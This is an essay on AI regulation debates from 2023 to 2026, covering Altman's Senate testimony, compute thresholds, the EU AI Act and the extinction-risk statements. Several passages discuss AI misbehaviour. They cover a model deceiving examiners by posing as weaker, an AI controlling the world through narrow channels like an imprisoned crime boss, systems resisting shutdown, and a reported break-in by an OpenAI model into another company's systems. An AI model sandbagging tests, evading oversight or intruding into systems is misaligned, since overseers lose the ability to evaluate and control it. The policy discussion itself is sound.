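According to leaked figures Mowshowitz cited in *AI #12*, Google's PaLM 2 had 340 billion weights and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would therefore have taken about 6 × (3.4 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹²), or 7.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A week later, *AI #13* relayed a proposal from the researcher known as Davidad to set the threshold at about 10²⁴ operations, which would cover PaLM 2 and GPT-4 but not GPT-3 or LLaMA.

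Altman acknowledged that the compute threshold would have to come down as researchers found more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay below a fixed threshold with a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. Such a threshold can therefore govern release, but a licence to train has to be based on compute or on a forecast of the model's abilities.

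### Altman's worst fear

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said jobs were his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was.

Altman said he expected some jobs to disappear and better ones to replace them, and he called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". After the other two witnesses had answered, Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, and said he didn't think it was employment. Blumenthal let Altman answer again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

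Mowshowitz thought that Altman had "read the room" and made a strategic decision not to mention that everyone might die, while hinting at it for those paying attention. The evidence supports this reading, since Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us" and could have corrected Blumenthal in a sentence. In one of the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Arthur B. thought it was reasonable for Blumenthal to assume that Altman meant jobs, because someone who believed that AI might literally kill everyone would be unlikely to rush to build it.

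The rest of the record makes Altman's evasion look less complete. His test for whether models could escape answered Kennedy's hypothesis about AI killing everyone. He told Hirono that present models didn't need licences, and that he wanted them because of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across the board. Near the end he asked the senators to spend time on the risks of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away, and Blumenthal replied that he and Altman had discussed this in private. But without the danger of extinction as an argument, senators had little reason to prefer licensing to IBM's milder plan. Mowshowitz was too sweeping when he concluded from the opening statements that no one involved cared about existential risk, since both Altman and Kennedy plainly had it in mind.

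### Did OpenAI want a moat?

While the senators were still making their opening statements, Mowshowitz saw angry Twitter posts accusing the companies of asking for regulation to enrich themselves. The posts were alleging regulatory capture, in which a regulator or the rules themselves come to serve the firms being regulated. A licence costs a large company little but may be more than a small one can afford. Less than two weeks earlier, the leaked Google memo had argued that OpenAI had no moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, so it was easy to suspect that Altman wanted regulation to provide one. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023) made the accusation at length in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, arguing that wanting the government's help to corner a market, but not to ensure product safety, is really hostility to regulation.

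Marcus also raised this danger at the hearing, warning that rules could turn into something like greenwashing, where "only the big players can do it". Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they watch, and proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, because they can take a decade. Mowshowitz thought they might shut down commercial chatbots or drive users to open models, where there is nobody to sue, but would otherwise be of little use. Lawsuits can't prevent extinction, because courts act after the harm.

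Mowshowitz didn't believe that Altman was mainly after profit. "Our fates are rather linked", he wrote, and he pointed out that Altman had no equity in OpenAI, as Altman had told Kennedy under oath. Eli Dourado, an opponent of the plan, also doubted that Altman's motives were selfish. He thought Altman was "wrong on the merits" and wanted people to debate the merits. The economist Robin Hanson went further, saying that our view of dominant firms seeking regulation shouldn't depend much on how sincere their chief executives seem. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but replied that the critics had brought up motives first, as evidence that the policy was bad.

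Hanson has the stronger argument, since Altman could propose a good law for selfish reasons, or sincerely propose one that happens to protect his company. His sincerity matters only for how far legislators should rely on him for the details, and he had offered to send Kennedy a list of people qualified to run the agency.

The details Altman had given so far didn't look like an attempt to shut out competitors. He told the senators that the pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and that regulation OpenAI could handle might crush a start-up. Alexey Guzey remarked that if Altman was trying to pull up the ladder behind him, explicitly asking legislators not to do so was a pretty stupid strategy. Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever repeated the point in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), saying they wanted no licences or audits below "a significant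 capability threshold". For the largest projects, they proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect them, require audits and restrict release. They also suggested that governments could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year.

The blog Jabberwocking objected to the threshold because superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away, so OpenAI was offering to regulate something that didn't exist and asking for its actual products to be left alone. OpenAI itself thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years, which makes the offer less empty. The three men did, though, consider the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. Altman also told Booker that there were benefits in having only a few companies at the leading edge, because the government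 would have fewer to watch. That is a reasonable view about safety, but a leading company would also benefit if the government accepted it.

Mowshowitz called OpenAI's statement about as good as anyone could reasonably expect, apart from its lack of detail and its treatment of the technical problem. OpenAI justified building superintelligence by saying that it would bring great benefits and would be very hard to stop, but Mowshowitz also wanted some reason to think the company could build it safely. He conceded that regulations always end up favouring insiders to some extent, whatever the intent. Altman was concerned for small developers, so critics who feared for open models were wrong to see a hidden purpose in his proposal. Mowshowitz, however, openly favoured excluding small developers, writing that "in this one case I'm pretty into shutting out the little guy".

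AI #14 discussed proposals that Microsoft and DeepMind published in the last week of May. Microsoft supported licensing both highly capable models and the data centres that run them, and asked for emergency brakes on AI systems that control infrastructure such as the electricity grid. The DeepMind researchers focused on testing whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to. They wanted developers to use the results in deciding whether to continue training or release the model. Their proposal supplied some of the detail missing from Altman's second point.

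### The case for waiting

Mowshowitz usually opposes regulation, but he made an exception for AI because he saw a risk that it would kill everyone or take control of the future. Without that risk, he wrote, "I too would oppose regulations". He repeated the point when others compared an AI agency to the FDA, which he regards as harmful. Someone can reject his premise and still want rules, as Marcus did because of bad medical advice and election lies. Accepting the premise also doesn't establish that a licence would help.

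The journalist Timothy Lee gave good reasons for that doubt in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. As far as he could tell, hardly anyone had worked out what a licensing system would look like, and the legal scholar Margot Kaminski told him she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's idea. Republicans and Democrats would disagree about which answers from a chatbot were harmful enough to keep it off the market. Courts would probably strike down any law that required a licence to generate political speech. A harmless model could become part of a dangerous system once connected to software that makes plans and carries them out. Lee's best objection was that a superintelligent AI of the kind Altman feared, if it were good at deceiving people, could pass the government's test by pretending to be weaker and kinder than it is.

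Lee also questioned the lesson the senators drew from social media. He doubted that Congress could have foreseen its harms 10 or 20 years earlier, and pointed out that people still didn't agree on how to fix them. He suggested waiting a year or two. Meanwhile, Congress could pay for research on AI's harms and create an agency to investigate weaknesses in computer security, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Such an agency would be useful whether the attackers were people or machines.

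In *AI #13* Mowshowitz called Lee's case more thoughtful than most and agreed that Congress should take its time drafting, but disagreed that there was nothing to draft. Altman had described a fairly definite rule, which was to register, license and test the largest models and leave the smaller ones alone for now. As far as Mowshowitz could see, nobody was turning it into legislative language, and he considered having his small policy organisation, Balsa, do it.

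He had no answer there to the problem of a model that deceives its examiners. Such deception is a serious problem for a licence to release a model but less so for a limit on training, because a regulator can count chips and electricity without testing the model. This favours the cruder of Altman's two thresholds, the one based on computing power.

### The European draft

A committee vote in the European Parliament on 11 May had produced a new draft of the EU's AI Act. Mowshowitz understood it to "essentially ban open source models outright" and also to ban API access, the use of a model through its maker's servers. He expected that no company's lawyers would ever consider a model like GPT-4 compliant. He called the rules incredibly stupid as consumer protection, but said they might not be stupid at all as a way to slow AI down. He found no sign, though, that the drafters had thought about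 extinction.

Mowshowitz based his reading of the Act on a hostile article, which he quoted at length. Its writer cited the draft by page and described fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, "unlicensed" models, and liability for the code-sharing site GitHub if it hosted them. Mowshowitz linked to the full draft, but his summary follows the article closely.

Lee described the same draft much more calmly. Before a European company could build a product on a model like GPT-4, the model's maker would have to tell regulators how it had trained the model, what the model could do and how it was reducing the risks. Critics feared that American companies would be unable or unwilling to comply and that open projects couldn't afford to. The hostile article had presented these predicted effects of a disclosure requirement as a ban.

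The committee text supports Lee. It set duties for makers of such models whether they offered them as a service or under an open licence, which would make no sense if either were illegal. The makers had to document and register their models, but didn't need a regulator's permission to release them. The alarm about open models had some basis, because the draft exempted most open software but expressly excluded these models.

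The law that the EU adopted in 2024 is gentler on makers of open models. It exempts them from most documentation duties unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Makers of any model above that threshold must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. PaLM 2, at 7.3 × 10²⁴, would have been just below the threshold. Altman had called this kind of threshold the easiest, but the Act does not require a licence.

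Mowshowitz had also predicted, more mildly, that large companies would reach an arrangement with the EU and that Europeans would get some features late. This forecast has held up better. In his paraphrase of a later Senate hearing, Altman complains that OpenAI's European releases take longer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others. Those duties mostly depend on what people use a system for, which is the kind of rule IBM had recommended.

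### US policy after the hearing

Congress never created the agency Altman proposed. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly using independent experts. The promise was voluntary, and there were no licences to withdraw from a company that broke it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a compute threshold, but it only required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

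Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's post on the hearing, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, he replied: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He still thought that "some policy is good", but as he "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that it would go too far. He had come to oppose the most important part of his 2023 plan, a check that a model must pass before its public release.

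Mowshowitz quotes a comparison of the two hearings by Peter Wildeford, who asked what had changed. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which was very different under Trump. He called the result "rather grim" and counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk from anyone, and none of existential risk.

The reversal is hard to explain for both sides of the argument over regulatory capture. If licensing was a scheme to protect OpenAI's lead, Altman gave it up while the company still had rivals to keep out, although an American licence would have done little against the cheap Chinese models that worried the senators by then. But the reversal also weakens Mowshowitz's 2023 defence that Altman was mainly motivated by the danger, since the danger had hardly shrunk in two years. Hanson's advice looks wise in retrospect, because anyone who had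 supported licensing on the strength of Altman's apparent sincerity would have had to change their mind when he did.

In the same month, House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Mowshowitz objected less to overriding the states than to replacing their laws with nothing: "It is quite another to have your offer be nothing." He expected the Senate's budget rules to block the measure, but senators voted it down 99 to 1 in July 2025. Lee's year or two had passed by then, and Congress had spent it arguing about whether anyone should regulate AI at all.

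## The one-sentence statement on extinction risk

Two weeks after Sam Altman avoided the subject of human extinction in the Senate, he signed a 22-word statement about it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

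Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The chief executives of three leading laboratories come next: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Further down are Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, a former UN disarmament chief and professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also mentions a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes, and notes that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. Mowshowitz signed, but the center left his name off the published list.

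CAIS gave two reasons for the statement. People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would make that easier. It would also create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who worries in private but expects her colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, and her silence leads the next researcher to expect the same. Both could learn from an anonymous survey that others share their concern. A public list also shows them that Hinton, and perhaps the head of their own company, has already voiced that concern.

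### What the signatories agreed to

Signatories accepted that the danger is real, that people can reduce it, and that doing so belongs with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't have to take a position on how likely extinction is, when it might come, how AI would cause it or which policy would help. In a reaction Mowshowitz collected in AI #14, George McGowan guessed that this was the strongest wording all the important signatories could accept, so whoever had the lowest estimate of the risk set the limit. If he was right, the signatories agreed on a minimum, and we can't infer from their signatures that Altman shares Hinton's estimate.

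The economist Garett Jones admired the word "mitigating", because halving a small risk certainly counts. He also thought that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war allowed for a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz disagreed about the range, since "extinction" is unambiguous, but he accepted the point about small risks and wrote that even the low end of the plausible range would justify the effort. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and halving it would save 40 million lives on average. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion could reasonably ignore it.

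Mowshowitz added that the world was also doing too little about pandemics and nuclear war. He meant this as a criticism of governments, but it also exposes a weakness in the comparison, because a government could treat AI as it treats pandemics and still do very little.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 had asked for much more than the statement did. It called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and many who feared AI disagreed with the halt, the threshold or the length. Mowshowitz thought the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, thought it asked for too little, and wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Bengio signed both the letter and the statement, while Hinton,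 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the statement.

### Why Mowshowitz called it a very good sentence

Mowshowitz liked the statement for its plain wording, its signatories and the response to it. A month earlier, much of the coverage of Hinton's resignation had left out existential risk. This time the New York Times put "Risk of Extinction" in its headline, and CNN ran the story at the top of its front page. Peter Hartree, whom Mowshowitz quoted, said it was unprecedented for a chief executive to say that his company's activities might kill everyone, and three had now done so on one day.

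He also contrasted two White House press briefings. At the end of March, a reporter read out Yudkowsky's line about everyone on Earth dying, and people in the room laughed. When a reporter asked about the CAIS statement two months later, "no one laughed", and the press secretary gave a serious answer. Mowshowitz wrote that this gave him hope.

The argument for extinction risk had hardly changed in those two months, but three chief executives and two Turing Award winners were harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky, one alarmed writer. People could now talk about the risk without embarrassment, which is what CAIS wanted, but the White House had made no promises.

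Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, concluded that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate" and that people should spend less time arguing with sceptics and more on solutions. Mowshowitz agreed that more effort should go to solutions but doubted that the argument would ever end. Simeon, an AI safety advocate, found it laughable to announce a risk to humanity's existence and then recommend risk assessments.

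### Who controls the technology

On the day CAIS published the statement, a philosopher and two computer scientists replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power, that the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and that the regulations those executives proposed would strengthen that position. They also thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI could, and much sooner.

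They also argued that the right response depends on how soon the danger could arrive. If the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger is further off, as Lazar and colleagues suspected most signatories believed, the harms AI is already doing should come first. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle future risks if it won't do the hard work of addressing present ones.

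Mowshowitz can answer much of this from what he wrote in AI #14. He strongly opposed training and releasing the next generation of models, which comes close to accepting the demand to stop. He also agreed with Andrew Critch, a researcher who put the chance of doom at about 80 percent, that protecting the fabric of society is part of preventing extinction. On that view, work against mass unemployment and deepfakes also helps prevent extinction. Urgency also depends on how long prevention takes. Engineers have to start repairing a dam now if it will fail in ten years and the repairs take ten years.

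The point about rogue humans is an objection to one reading of the statement. Just before publishing the statement, CAIS posted an account of Bengio's views, which DW summarised. The first danger on his list was a malicious person giving an AI harmful instructions.

Mowshowitz has no good answer on power. He joked that he welcomed everyone who had just discovered that regulation serves insiders, and hoped they would now oppose it in other industries too. But he accepted in AI #12 that a few companies would benefit from the rules he wanted. If he is right about extinction, that may be acceptable. Lazar and his co-authors wanted the public to decide, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all.

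### The missing mechanism

A week after the statement, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, wrote to his readers that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. In Ng (2023), *Existential Risk?*, he accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power. He respected Hinton and Bengio enough to keep an open mind, and promised to ask people who might explain the danger to him. This was a fair request, because the statement doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone.

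AI #14, published before this letter, quoted a tweet in which Ng named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real threats to large parts of humanity. He wanted AI to go faster because he expected it to help with all three. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who brings up asteroids isn't doing the maths. The last impact to cause a mass extinction was 66 million years ago, which suggests a risk of very roughly one in 660,000 per century. Speeding up AI to protect against asteroids would be worthwhile only if it added less risk than that. This rebuts the asteroid argument, but pandemics are far more likely, and it doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

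Bengio had begun to do so. Besides malicious users, he worried that people might specify a goal badly, that an AI might adopt harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless one, and that competition might favour systems that protect themselves. These are reasons an AI might act against people. Two weeks earlier, in *AI #12*, Mowshowitz had discussed whether an AI could succeed. He quoted a comparison with El Chapo and other crime bosses who ran their empires from prison through a few narrow channels; an AI with internet access would have an easier job.

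The economist Arnold Kling had a better objection than Ng's. He argued that making a pencil or a computer chip takes the specialised work of millions of people, so an AI that killed everyone would soon run out of chips and destroy itself. Mowshowitz answered that a capable AI could keep people working until they had built robots to replace them, or find an entirely different way to make what it needed. He admitted that robotics was still beyond human engineers, and that this might keep people alive for longer. His answer requires an AI much better than people at engineering. Readers who doubt that anyone will build one soon, as Ng probably does, have no reason to accept it.

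### Other people who were not worried

Robin Hanson objected to valuing humanity in particular. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Hanson's view is that natural selection will change our descendants beyond recognition, and that only universal mind control and giving up on space could prevent it, so he asks why we should mind if our successors are machines. Mowshowitz called the argument "remarkably anti-persuasive" and expected that people who understood it would come to favour the policies Hanson opposes. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't refute Hanson. A more direct reply would be that slow change over many generations kills nobody, whereas the statement is about an event that could kill everyone now alive.

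Jeni Tennison, who works on data policy, pointed out that people, companies and governments already do all the things DeepMind's researchers proposed to test AI for, such as resisting shutdown, finding security flaws and influencing people. She therefore saw no reason to single out AI. Mowshowitz said only that he didn't think these considerations supported her conclusion, and that he hadn't yet had time to evaluate the paper. He could have said that societies use police, courts and rival powers to control people and companies, with difficulty, and that nobody had shown those methods would work on software that can copy itself.

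The writer Brian Chau worried about what very capable AI would do, but he expected progress to slow soon because several of its drivers, beginning with hardware, were close to their limits. Mowshowitz replied that investment was growing by orders of magnitude and that he kept coming across obvious ideas nobody had tried. He was right, and by July 2026 the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research.

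### Signing and building

Many critics questioned the signatories' motives. The law professor Ryan Calo suggested that a far-fetched danger suited the companies because guarding against it would require little change to their business, while dealing with AI's effects on labour and privacy would be expensive. Mowshowitz answered that he would love it if preventing extinction were that cheap. Others called the statement marketing. Haydn Belfield, a researcher Mowshowitz quoted, counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories, and they had no products to promote. His count is a good defence of the list as a whole, but not of the three chief executives.

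The former congressman Denver Riggleman asked whether those executives were going to stop development, and said he didn't think so. He was right, but the statement doesn't oblige signatories to stop building AI, so they didn't break their word. They did gain a reputation for candour while giving up almost nothing. In AI #12, Mowshowitz described Altman as acting in good faith on a mistaken view of the danger, and as having "put us all at huge risk" as a result. He thought trying to change Altman's mind was highly promising. In AI #14, he still held OpenAI responsible for starting a race.

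Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in Time that week that the companies might be wrong to think they are in a race. She compared them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Each person thinks they can sprint more carefully than the next, but if the ice breaks everyone falls in, so even a selfish person may do best to go slowly.

Whether she is right depends on how dangerous haste is. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth *V*. If both are careful, each can expect half of it. If one sprints while the other is careful, it wins the whole prize, unless its haste causes a catastrophe, which has probability *q* and costs *L*. Sprinting then pays if

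(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* > *V*/2, which means *q* < *V* / (2(*V* + *L*))

If an executive considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good, the limit is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. An executive who puts the danger at 2 percent will sprint and one who puts it at 10 percent won't, though either could have signed the statement. The calculation changes if the rival is already sprinting, because an executive who holds back then gives up the prize and removes only part of the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories in this position. Their leaders increasingly agreed that progress might have to slow, and Altman said he had discussed the "need" for it, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

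### What the public thought

Ordinary Americans were already worried about AI before the statement appeared. In a poll that Mowshowitz cited in AI #12, 61 percent agreed that AI "poses a risk to civilization", 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* put the share of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival at 73 percent. The two polls asked different questions, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure a rise in fear. A person can be concerned about something without agreeing that it poses a risk, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying.

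YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time and shows that the subject has become more partisan. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent.

Few voters treat extinction risk from AI as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent of whom thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction therefore ranked at least two other issues higher. CAIS had made the fear respectable, or at least the fear had become common, but most people who held it didn't vote on it.

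### Later statements

Mowshowitz had been glad the pause letter existed, though he wouldn't sign it. In October 2025 he took this back in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing: "This was a mistake. I was wrong". He now thought the letter had weakened the effect of the better CAIS statement, because opponents had for years used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He is well placed to know how people argue about AI, but he offered no other evidence. The letter may also have helped by making the statement look moderate when it appeared two months later.

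The occasion for this was the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Hinton and Mowshowitz both signed. More than 32,000 people had signed when Mowshowitz wrote, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the center's own 2023 statement as an attempt to establish a consensus and the new statement as also calling for action.

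| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Some of those who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Bengio |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until it is safe and the public wants it | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice |
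| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Amodei and more than 1,200 other laboratory employees |

The policy analyst Dean Ball called the 2025 statement counterproductive. He argued that only a global body with almost unchecked power could enforce the ban it called for, and that the statement's supporters wouldn't like such a body. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police, which is true, but Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that this mattered. Ease of policing matters a good deal for whether a ban would work, but less for whether people may say they want one.

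Nine months later Ball was working at OpenAI, and he signed the next statement. In it, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that if AI automated AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down by itself. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who also signed, put the number of signatories at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467* and called such statements an "essential prerequisite" for dealing with the problem.

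OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and said it had noticeably raised his hopes. An OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which made the question of control more concrete. But by one count he quoted, only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, though senior people were much better represented.

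The 2026 text includes the request that the CAIS statement lacked, but not the word "extinction". Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused its writers of softening the danger by opening with the statement that a dramatically better future was "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the softest sentence in the letter, but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have lost important signatures. He had praised the 2023 statement for stating the danger plainly, but now accepted a vaguer description in exchange for a practical request.

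In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for more capable systems. No company would then have to slow down alone. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who had signed the employees' letter, had already pointed out that competitors who agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law.
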